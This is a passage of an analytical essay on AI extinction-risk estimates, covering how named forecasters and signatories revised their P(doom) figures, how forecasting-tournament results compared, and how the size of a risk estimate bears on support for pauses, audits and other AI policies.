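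Gowers had put off reading about AI risk because he feared where it might lead. He asked whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years, he could look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to prevent it. His reluctance fits Tversky's suggestion that people disregard unpleasant information. Some readers may therefore avoid the arguments behind a high number, while others are drawn to them.

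### People who revised their figures

Dan Hendrycks's estimate rose from about 20% to over 80% in the two years to 2023, which multiplied his odds by at least 16. The increase is among the largest on record. AI's rapid improvement over those two years is an obvious possible explanation. But the two figures circulate without an explanation of the change, and there is no evidence that another person's estimate influenced him.

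Aaronson has explained himself at greater length, though not always seriously. Aaronson, in *On being wrong about AI*, a post from December 2023, joked that he had reached his 2% by a "rigorous Bayesian methodology". He took the geometric mean of the figure his most worried friends would consider sane, about 50%, and the one everybody else he knew would, about 0.1%. This way, both camps would sneer at him equally. The arithmetic does work:

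√(0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.022, or about 2%

An ordinary average would have given him 25%. If there is any truth in the joke, the best-known low figure among the signatories was already a compromise between other people's numbers.

In the same post, Aaronson wrote that the 2% was for one classic scenario, in which a superintelligent AI pursues some pointless goal, such as making paperclips, and destroys humanity along the way. Already in 2023, he gave "a much higher probability" to an existential catastrophe in which AI was one cause among several. His October 2026 range of 5–50% was for that broader kind of event, so at least some of the difference between the two figures comes from the different questions rather than a change of mind, although he has also become more worried since 2023.

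Aaronson changed his mind dramatically about when powerful AI would arrive. On a podcast with Yudkowsky in 2009, he said that it might take thousands of years, and he repeated the claim when Yudkowsky was incredulous. He revised his view only around the time of the pandemic, when he saw evidence from the performance of actual systems that a revolution in generative AI was close, and he accepted a job at OpenAI. He now thinks his mistake was to demand proof only from people who predicted a dramatic change, and not from those who expected things to stay the same.

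Geoffrey Hinton is the clearest example of a signatory citing other people's opinions as a reason for his number. But he adjusts for those opinions in the same way each time, and his published range of 10–20% was the same in October 2026 as in 2024, when a Guardian headline reported that he had shortened the odds. The usual lists give no later figure for Yoshua Bengio than his 20% from July 2023, so they show no revision.

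The economics blogger Noah Smith told Shapira, the host of *Doom Debates*, that his estimate had risen since a couple of months earlier, when he put the risk of total extinction at 0.1%. His reason was that he had come to think extremely powerful AI would resemble a genie before it resembled a god, and that a genie is more dangerous. He did not mention anyone else's percentage in explaining the change.

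*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how its writer's estimate rose from 3.38% to 17.42% in just over a year. The writer had reached the lower figure after a live debate with Shapira, who put the risk at roughly 50%, so the two remained far apart even after the writer had heard Shapira's number and the case for it. Other people have lowered their estimates. *My AI vibes are shifting*, another post on the forum, describes a drop from about 5% to about 1%, which the writer worked out in half an hour and attributed to "vibes".

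None of these people says they changed their estimate because they saw someone else's. That doesn't prove such influence is rare. Someone who became worried because all their colleagues were worried would probably remember their colleagues' arguments, and would find it more respectable to cite the arguments than the worry.

### The first forecasts with known answers

Events can also show whose forecasts deserve more trust. By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers. (The total is larger than the 59 mentioned earlier because it counts different dates and versions separately.) The organisers described the results in September 2025 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI had progressed faster than both groups expected, and the superforecasters had been further off:

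| What AI achieved | Domain experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

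AI systems reached the Olympiad standard in July 2025. The experts had given that outcome nearly four times the probability the superforecasters had, and the ratio for the other three outcomes was between two and four. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts as forecasters of AI by a factor of about 65. They aren't independent, because anyone who underestimated the general rate of progress would have underestimated the chance of all four. It is more cautious to count them as a single surprise, worth a factor of perhaps three or four.

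The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Across all the questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate.

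The Forecasting Research Institute then checked whether the participants who had been most accurate so far held any particular view of the long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, for AI and for the other dangers. Relying only on the best short-term forecasters would therefore leave much the same range of extinction estimates as before.

The superforecasters' proven record did not carry over to AI progress, which weakens the common argument that their record makes their low figures more trustworthy. But the experts' better forecasts of AI progress are not evidence that their 3% for extinction is more credible than the superforecasters' 0.38%. Someone can foresee how fast AI will learn mathematics and still misjudge whether people will be able to control it.

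The accuracy scores are also a limited test of the skill that matters. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A person can score well on such questions by expecting the world to stay as it is, the habit Aaronson blames for his mistake in 2009.

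More of the XPT's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by a factor of nine, but again it would be evidence only about the arrival of AI, not its later effects on people.

### New dates for powerful AI

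The underestimates continued after the XPT. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared various groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it. Their error was small, as things they predicted within six months typically took between six and 18 months. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030 and was accused of believing company hype. He now thinks those forecasts were too slow as well.

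Some forecasters changed their dates in response to this progress. On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo runs, published a large revision to its forecasts. Everyone who wrote the update now considers 2027 the likely year for AI that can replace the best human AI researchers, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before then, even the member with the shortest timeline had given it only an even chance of happening by the end of 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

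A person's timeline, or forecast of when powerful AI will exist, can change a lot without much effect on their estimate of the risk. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of being built by 2100 and, if built, a 20% chance of causing extinction. The risk is then 10%. If they become 95% sure it will be built by 2100, the risk rises to 19%. But if they were already 95% sure and only move the expected date from 2045 to 2028, the risk by 2100 stays at 19%, unless the earlier date also leaves too little time for safety work. Most participants in the adversarial collaboration were close to the second case, since both groups already expected AI to outperform humans in nearly every field by 2100. The XPT's superforecasters thought AGI unlikely by 2070, so a change in timeline could affect their estimates more, but even assuming AGI by then raised their median for extinction only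 to 1%.

Paul Christiano's recent statements sound more urgent than those he made in 2023, but they don't amount to a new P(doom). *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that in September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Two months later, in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said that without a slowdown there was a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year. That figure doesn't include the chance that the system actually overthrows anyone, so it can't be compared with the 22% he gave for an AI takeover in 2023. He also thought no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

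Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil likewise had separate disagreements about when advanced AI would arrive and how it would behave. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil saw about a 20% chance of an explosive improvement that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo saw more than 50%. They agreed that the gap wasn't huge, although their odds differ by a factor of at least four, and Patel found them agreeing on much more than he had expected. They still disagreed about how well AI systems would treat people if the systems were far more numerous and capable than people, and about whether the fairly good behaviour of current systems is a reliable guide. That dispute bears on the risk, and agreeing on a date would not have resolved it.

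Panels of experts have changed their views less abruptly than the AI Futures Project. The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel about AI in repeated rounds, called waves, and compares the same people's answers over time. By the eighth wave, 53% of the experts who had answered before thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the century", up from 38% in the first wave. The most common answer among superforecasters changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". Most individuals hardly moved, though. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first forecast. The experts' median date for AGI was 2050, more than two decades later than the AI Futures Project's date for AI that can replace the best AI researchers.

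The panel forecast the dangers of AI in its ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Experts and superforecasters both thought that AI would more likely than not cause a major harmful event by 2050, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports. They considered a global catastrophe much less likely. The experts' figures for AI killing at least 10% of humanity can be set beside those from 2022 and beside a set of forecasts by AI models, which appeared in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026):

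| Probability of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 5% | 12% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | 2% | 5% |
| Median of four AI models, September 2026 | 6% | 12.3% |

The 2026 experts' estimates of the risk of catastrophe were less than half those the AI experts gave in 2022, despite four years of unexpectedly fast progress. This doesn't show that anyone became less worried, because the two groups were different people answering slightly different questions, and the 2022 experts, who took part in the XPT, had unusually strong ties to effective altruism. But the comparison counts against the idea that rapid progress has generally raised expert estimates.

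None of the 2026 figures is for extinction. In the XPT, the AI experts thought catastrophe by 2100 was four times as likely as extinction, and the superforecasters thought it was five to six times as likely. If the same ratios held for the new panel, its 5% would imply about a 1% risk of extinction, which is between the two groups' 2022 estimates. This conversion is rough and doesn't replace asking the question again.

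The AI models' median is almost identical to the XPT experts' figures, but those figures may well have been in the models' training data, so the match isn't an independent check. The models' forecasts for 2050 also ranged widely, from 1.5% to 7.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that an AI model matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026. But that benchmark covers short-term questions, and among the XPT's human forecasters, accuracy on such questions had no connection with their views on the long-term risk.

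## Whether the disagreement matters for what to do

Since neither argument nor several years of fast progress has brought the estimates together, governments will have to act while people still disagree. Many who accept the Statement on AI Risk would say that this is no obstacle. If extinction is bad enough, a 1% chance and a 90% chance both justify making its prevention a priority, so the shared sentence doesn't need a shared number. The argument has four premises:

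1. Extinction would be so bad that even a small chance of it means a very large expected loss.
2. Everyone who accepts the warning sees at least a small chance of it.
3. People can reduce that chance.
4. What people should do depends little on how large the chance is.

Hardly anyone disputes that extinction would be terrible, but the argument depends on the loss being finite, so that some probabilities are too small to matter. If the loss were infinite, even a tiny chance of extinction would justify any sacrifice to reduce it. The same would be true of every other way humanity might end, so nobody could set priorities.

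A sceptic who puts the risk at one in a million may be in that position. One in a million means 8,000 expected deaths, about as many as die on the world's roads in two or three days. At least a tenth of the XPT's superforecasters gave even lower figures for extinction by 2100. The argument therefore applies to people who put the risk at 1% or at 90%, but not to everyone. The best reply is that a sceptic with so low an estimate must be almost certain that the people who say 10% are wrong.

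A high risk estimate doesn't guarantee support for prevention either. Someone who puts the risk at 99% but thinks nobody can make AI safe or stop companies from building it has no reason to fund safety work, while someone who puts it at 2% and thinks a modest research programme would remove most of it has a good reason.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because it ignores what the response costs.

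### The price at which the number matters

Suppose a measure removes a fraction *r* of the risk and costs *C*, while the catastrophe would cost *L*. For a person with credence *p*, the expected loss without the measure is *pL*. With the measure it falls to *p*(1 − *r*)*L*, but people also pay *C*. The measure is worth taking when

p × r × L > C, which is the same as p > C / (rL)

| Cost of the measure, as a share of L | Lowest credence if it removes a tenth of the risk | Lowest credence if it removes half |
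|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.002% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 5% | 50% | 10% |
| 20% | never worth it | 40% |

If a measure removes a tenth of the risk and costs 0.1% of *L*, nearly every signatory with a published estimate should accept it. If it costs 5% of *L*, Hendrycks and Tegmark should still accept it, but Buterin and Bengio should not. The shared sentence therefore supports cheap measures for nearly all signatories but doesn't settle whether to take costly ones. The last column shows that the decision also depends on how much risk a measure removes. If the measure costing 5% of *L* removed half of the risk, Buterin and Bengio should accept it too, even with their risk estimates unchanged.

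A government measure that delays the benefits of advanced AI could lead to deaths on a scale comparable to 5% of *L*, which is 400 million lives if we count only people alive today. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths and a treaty delayed it by ten years. The delay would lead to 300 million deaths, or 3.75% of *L*, so a treaty that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth it only to people who put the risk above 37.5%. If AI would prevent only one death in a hundred, the threshold would be 0.75%. Counting future generations, at 800 billion lives, would divide both thresholds by 100.

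A measure can also be worth its cost without being a priority. If a safety programme removed a tenth of the sceptic's one-in-a-million risk, it would save 800 lives in expectation and, at $1 million a life, be worth up to $800 million. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, so by this calculation even the sceptic could have supported 16 times as much. But if a health programme could save a life for $5,000, the same $800 million would save 160,000 people, and the sceptic would sensibly fund that first.

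### How much risk to accept for faster growth

Economists have applied similar reasoning to the most drastic measure, not building transformative AI at all. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner imagine a planner who wants the best for humanity as a whole. Without an AI takeover, the economy keeps growing at 1.75% a year. After a takeover by AI that shares human goals, it might grow at 30% a year. If the AI doesn't share those goals, everyone dies immediately.

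Call the total welfare in the first case W₀ and in the second W₁. The planner should refuse to build AI when

p > (W₁ − W₀) / W₁

This is the earlier threshold with *r* equal to 1, because not building AI removes the whole risk. The cost is the extra welfare people give up.

Whether the disagreement matters for what to do depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists express as a coefficient of risk aversion. The figures below are for a planner who discounts the future by 3% a year.

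| Coefficient of risk aversion | Highest risk of extinction the planner accepts |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | about 0.001% |

At a coefficient of 1 or less, enough wealth can make life better without limit. Above 1, wealth can improve life only up to a limit, and faster growth adds little once people are close to it, while extinction takes away everything. The economist Charles Jones described the same effect in 2024, writing that "consumption gains have sharply diminishing returns and life becomes increasingly valuable." He also considered that AI might cure diseases and lower death rates, which would make the gamble more attractive.

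Growiec and Prettner prefer a coefficient of 1.5, which they consider realistic. At that value, anyone who puts the risk above 0.28% should want to stop, including every signatory with a published figure and the median XPT superforecaster, at 0.38%. At a coefficient of 1, only people who put the risk above 45% should want to stop, such as Hendrycks and Tegmark. Two people with the same estimate of the risk can therefore disagree about building AI because they value wealth differently.

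The 0.28% threshold also depends heavily on the starting point. The published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the level at which the model treats being alive as no better than being dead, so they have almost reached the ceiling before AI arrives. If the factor were 100, the same formula would give a threshold of about 6%, between Aaronson's 2% and Bengio's 20%.

The model supports spending on safety more firmly than it supports stopping. Even with a coefficient of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because an economy growing at 30% a year would make up the loss in about seven years. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, and someone who would stop at 0.28% could agree with them, as could someone who would stop at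 45%.

### What signatories have backed since 2023

The planner can decide for the whole world, but real governments and companies have rivals. Signatories' positions since 2023 show how much difference having rivals makes.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The conditions for lifting the ban include broad scientific consensus that such AI would be safe. More than 71,000 people have signed. The institute lists Hinton, Bengio and Emad Mostaque among them, along with the Republican strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was national security adviser to President Obama.

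The July 2026 employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, made a smaller request, that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. Amodei and Hubinger signed, as did Joe Carlsmith, now at Anthropic.

Amodei went further in the autumn, calling for a slowdown in September and proposing legislation in November that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later models. But he still opposes a general pause.

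| Signatory of the 2023 Statement | Published estimate | Position on slowing AI |
|---|---|---|
| David Krueger | 75% | International moratorium and an end to making advanced AI chips |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 70% | Pause AI research as soon as possible (position of his AI Futures Project) |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Testing, waiting periods and government power to block dangerous models, but no general pause |
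| Yoshua Bengio | about 20% | Prohibition on superintelligence |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Prohibition on superintelligence |
| Demis Hassabis | above zero | Pause if other companies and countries did the same |

The two people with the highest estimates want the most drastic measures, as the threshold calculation predicts. The others don't fit this pattern. Amodei's estimate is slightly higher than Hinton's and Bengio's, yet they back a prohibition and he rejects a pause. The three figures are for different events, and Amodei's "really, really badly" may include outcomes much milder than extinction, but a reader who saw only the numbers would still not expect him to be the one who opposes stopping.

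Some of the contrast may come from the wording of the prohibition. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, a commentary on the 2025 statement, argued that any reasonable version of the ban would leave most AI development alone. On that reading, Hinton and Bengio have not endorsed a general pause either, only a limit on where development may lead. Amodei also wants to prevent AI from building its own successors without human involvement.

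Amodei rejects a pause for reasons other than the size of the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that people can build AI safely. In the threshold formula, greater benefits mean that a pause would sacrifice more. If careful development would already remove most of the risk, a pause could remove little more. A pause could even increase the risk if it let a less careful rival take the lead. In that case *r* is negative, and a higher credence in catastrophe strengthens the argument against pausing.

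Amodei also objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice", because he thinks the right choices could make the risks very small. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. Amodei's policy depends on this belief more than any other. He writes that if his company came to think safe AI was impossible, it would stop.

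The AI Futures Project disagrees with Amodei on these points. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter, so an international agreement is probably necessary. The group supports Amodei's proposals on risk assessment, testing and evaluators, but its modelling suggests that his waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. A 14-day version, which Anthropic has promised to try, would delay it by about two weeks if companies kept to it throughout.

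Even the AI Futures Project would make a pause depend on what China did. If negotiations failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, it would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Its policy, like Amodei's, therefore depends on beliefs about rivals, but the project is more hopeful about negotiation and less hopeful about making AI safe quickly.

Krueger is also more optimistic about an agreement than Amodei. He has called for "enforceable, international limits on AI capabilities", as Mattila reported, and thinks stopping production of advanced AI chips would be the most robust method. In October 2026 he co-authored a study that found a global pause of this kind feasible. His language has also become stronger since the 2023 Statement, which he helped to create and which called for "a global priority". In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding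 priority*, Krueger (2026) treats every other kind of resilience as pointless if humanity dies out.

Hassabis's position depends most openly on what others do. At Davos in early 2026, he said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed (Transformer, *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*). A company that stops alone falls behind and may barely reduce the risk, because its competitors carry on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company has reason to keep going even though all might be better off if everyone slowed down.

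Policy positions thus follow the numbers only loosely. The link at the top of the table may come from a shared cause. Someone who thinks that making AI safe will take decades has a reason both to expect catastrophe and to want a long halt. A policymaker would learn less from that person's probability than from their reasons for expecting safety research to be slow. Six well-known people are too few to establish how strong the link is among signatories in general, but they show that someone can put the risk at 25% without supporting a pause, or at 10–20% and still support a ban.

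### A joint list from opponents

People who disagree about the danger can also agree on policy. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly becomes superintelligent. The same month, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argued that AI would spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the recommendation in the Statement on AI Risk, which Kokotajlo signed.

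Members of the two groups met at a CSET workshop in July 2025 and spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future. They were surprised to find none. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted a list of 11 points they all accepted, which Asterisk published that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

Both groups want independent audits of AI systems during and after training, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. They agree that nobody has solved alignment and that current AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They also agree that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous, although only the *AI 2027* group expects AI to improve itself explosively.

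Most of these measures cost little compared with a catastrophe, and they are useful even if one never comes. Audits can find ordinary security flaws, and a government that understands AI can regulate it better whether or not the technology is dangerous. So someone who puts the chance of catastrophe near zero can still support them. The list doesn't include a pause, which the two groups would have had trouble agreeing on.

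Some of the agreement was temporary. All five forecasters thought that AI able to do virtually everything humans can do would probably not arrive before 2029. The AI Futures Project has since shortened its forecasts sharply, but its support for audits has not changed. Narayanan and Kapoor have explained in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find, and the joint list isn't an attempt to create one. Under many of the shared points, each group explains where it still disagrees. For example, both want research on alignment, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect other ways of controlling AI to help, while the *AI 2027* authors expect those to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

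### What a shared text gains and hides

The employees' letter contains no such explanations, and some of its signatories want very different things. The copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted in *Pacing the Frontier* includes 1,134 signatures, 70 of them with a public comment. David Clyde of OpenAI fears every path he can see that doesn't include a negotiated slowdown soon. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet. Dawn Song of Meta thinks that badly designed pacing could do more harm than good, and that the world may never need pacing at all.

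They can all sign because preparing a brake demands little compared with using one. Fortune (2026) called the letter's language careful and slightly vague. Mowshowitz thinks the drafters were deliberately vague, and right to be, because being more explicit about the danger would have lost them signatures. Within a day, the letter had more than 1,200 signatures and the support of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

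Such support can make coordination possible. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the letter would help create common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that people in China, America and the various companies can coordinate once they see that the others also want to slow down. If they are right, a vague letter can make a pause more worthwhile without changing anyone's estimate of the risk, because a pause removes more of the risk if everyone joins than if one company pauses alone.

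Nate Soares objected to what the letter left out. The letter begins by saying that AI could create a much better future but that this "is not guaranteed". Soares thought this was a strange way to describe a dispute over whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90%+ chance of destroying civilisation. He wrote that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once.

In his example, either figure would be enough to close the bridge, so people don't need to settle the dispute before acting. But the authorities do need to know that even the optimists see a serious danger, and the letter's opening leaves that out. The comparison also assumes that little is lost by closing the bridge and that no rival will open another one beside it, which Amodei disputes in the case of AI.

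Lawmakers seem to respond to numbers. Axios reported in September 2026 that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and called a briefing for senators, amid public alarm over Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate of over 10%. The Statement had been public for more than three years by then. But Coxon's accusations and the rapid progress of AI also contributed to the alarm.

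Some lawmakers have turned the general idea of pacing into a specific request. In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on AI companies to negotiate a joint framework for pacing development, with independent parties able to verify that each company follows it. Company employees could have signed *Pacing the Frontier* and still oppose this framework, and legislators cannot tell from the signatures how many of the signers do.

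Legislators couldn't learn this from a list of probabilities either, because Amodei and Hinton show that a person's estimate of the risk can be a poor guide to the policy they support. Legislators would learn more about a proposal such as Amodei's waiting period by asking signatories how much of the risk it would remove, what its drawbacks would be and what they expect China to do in the meantime.
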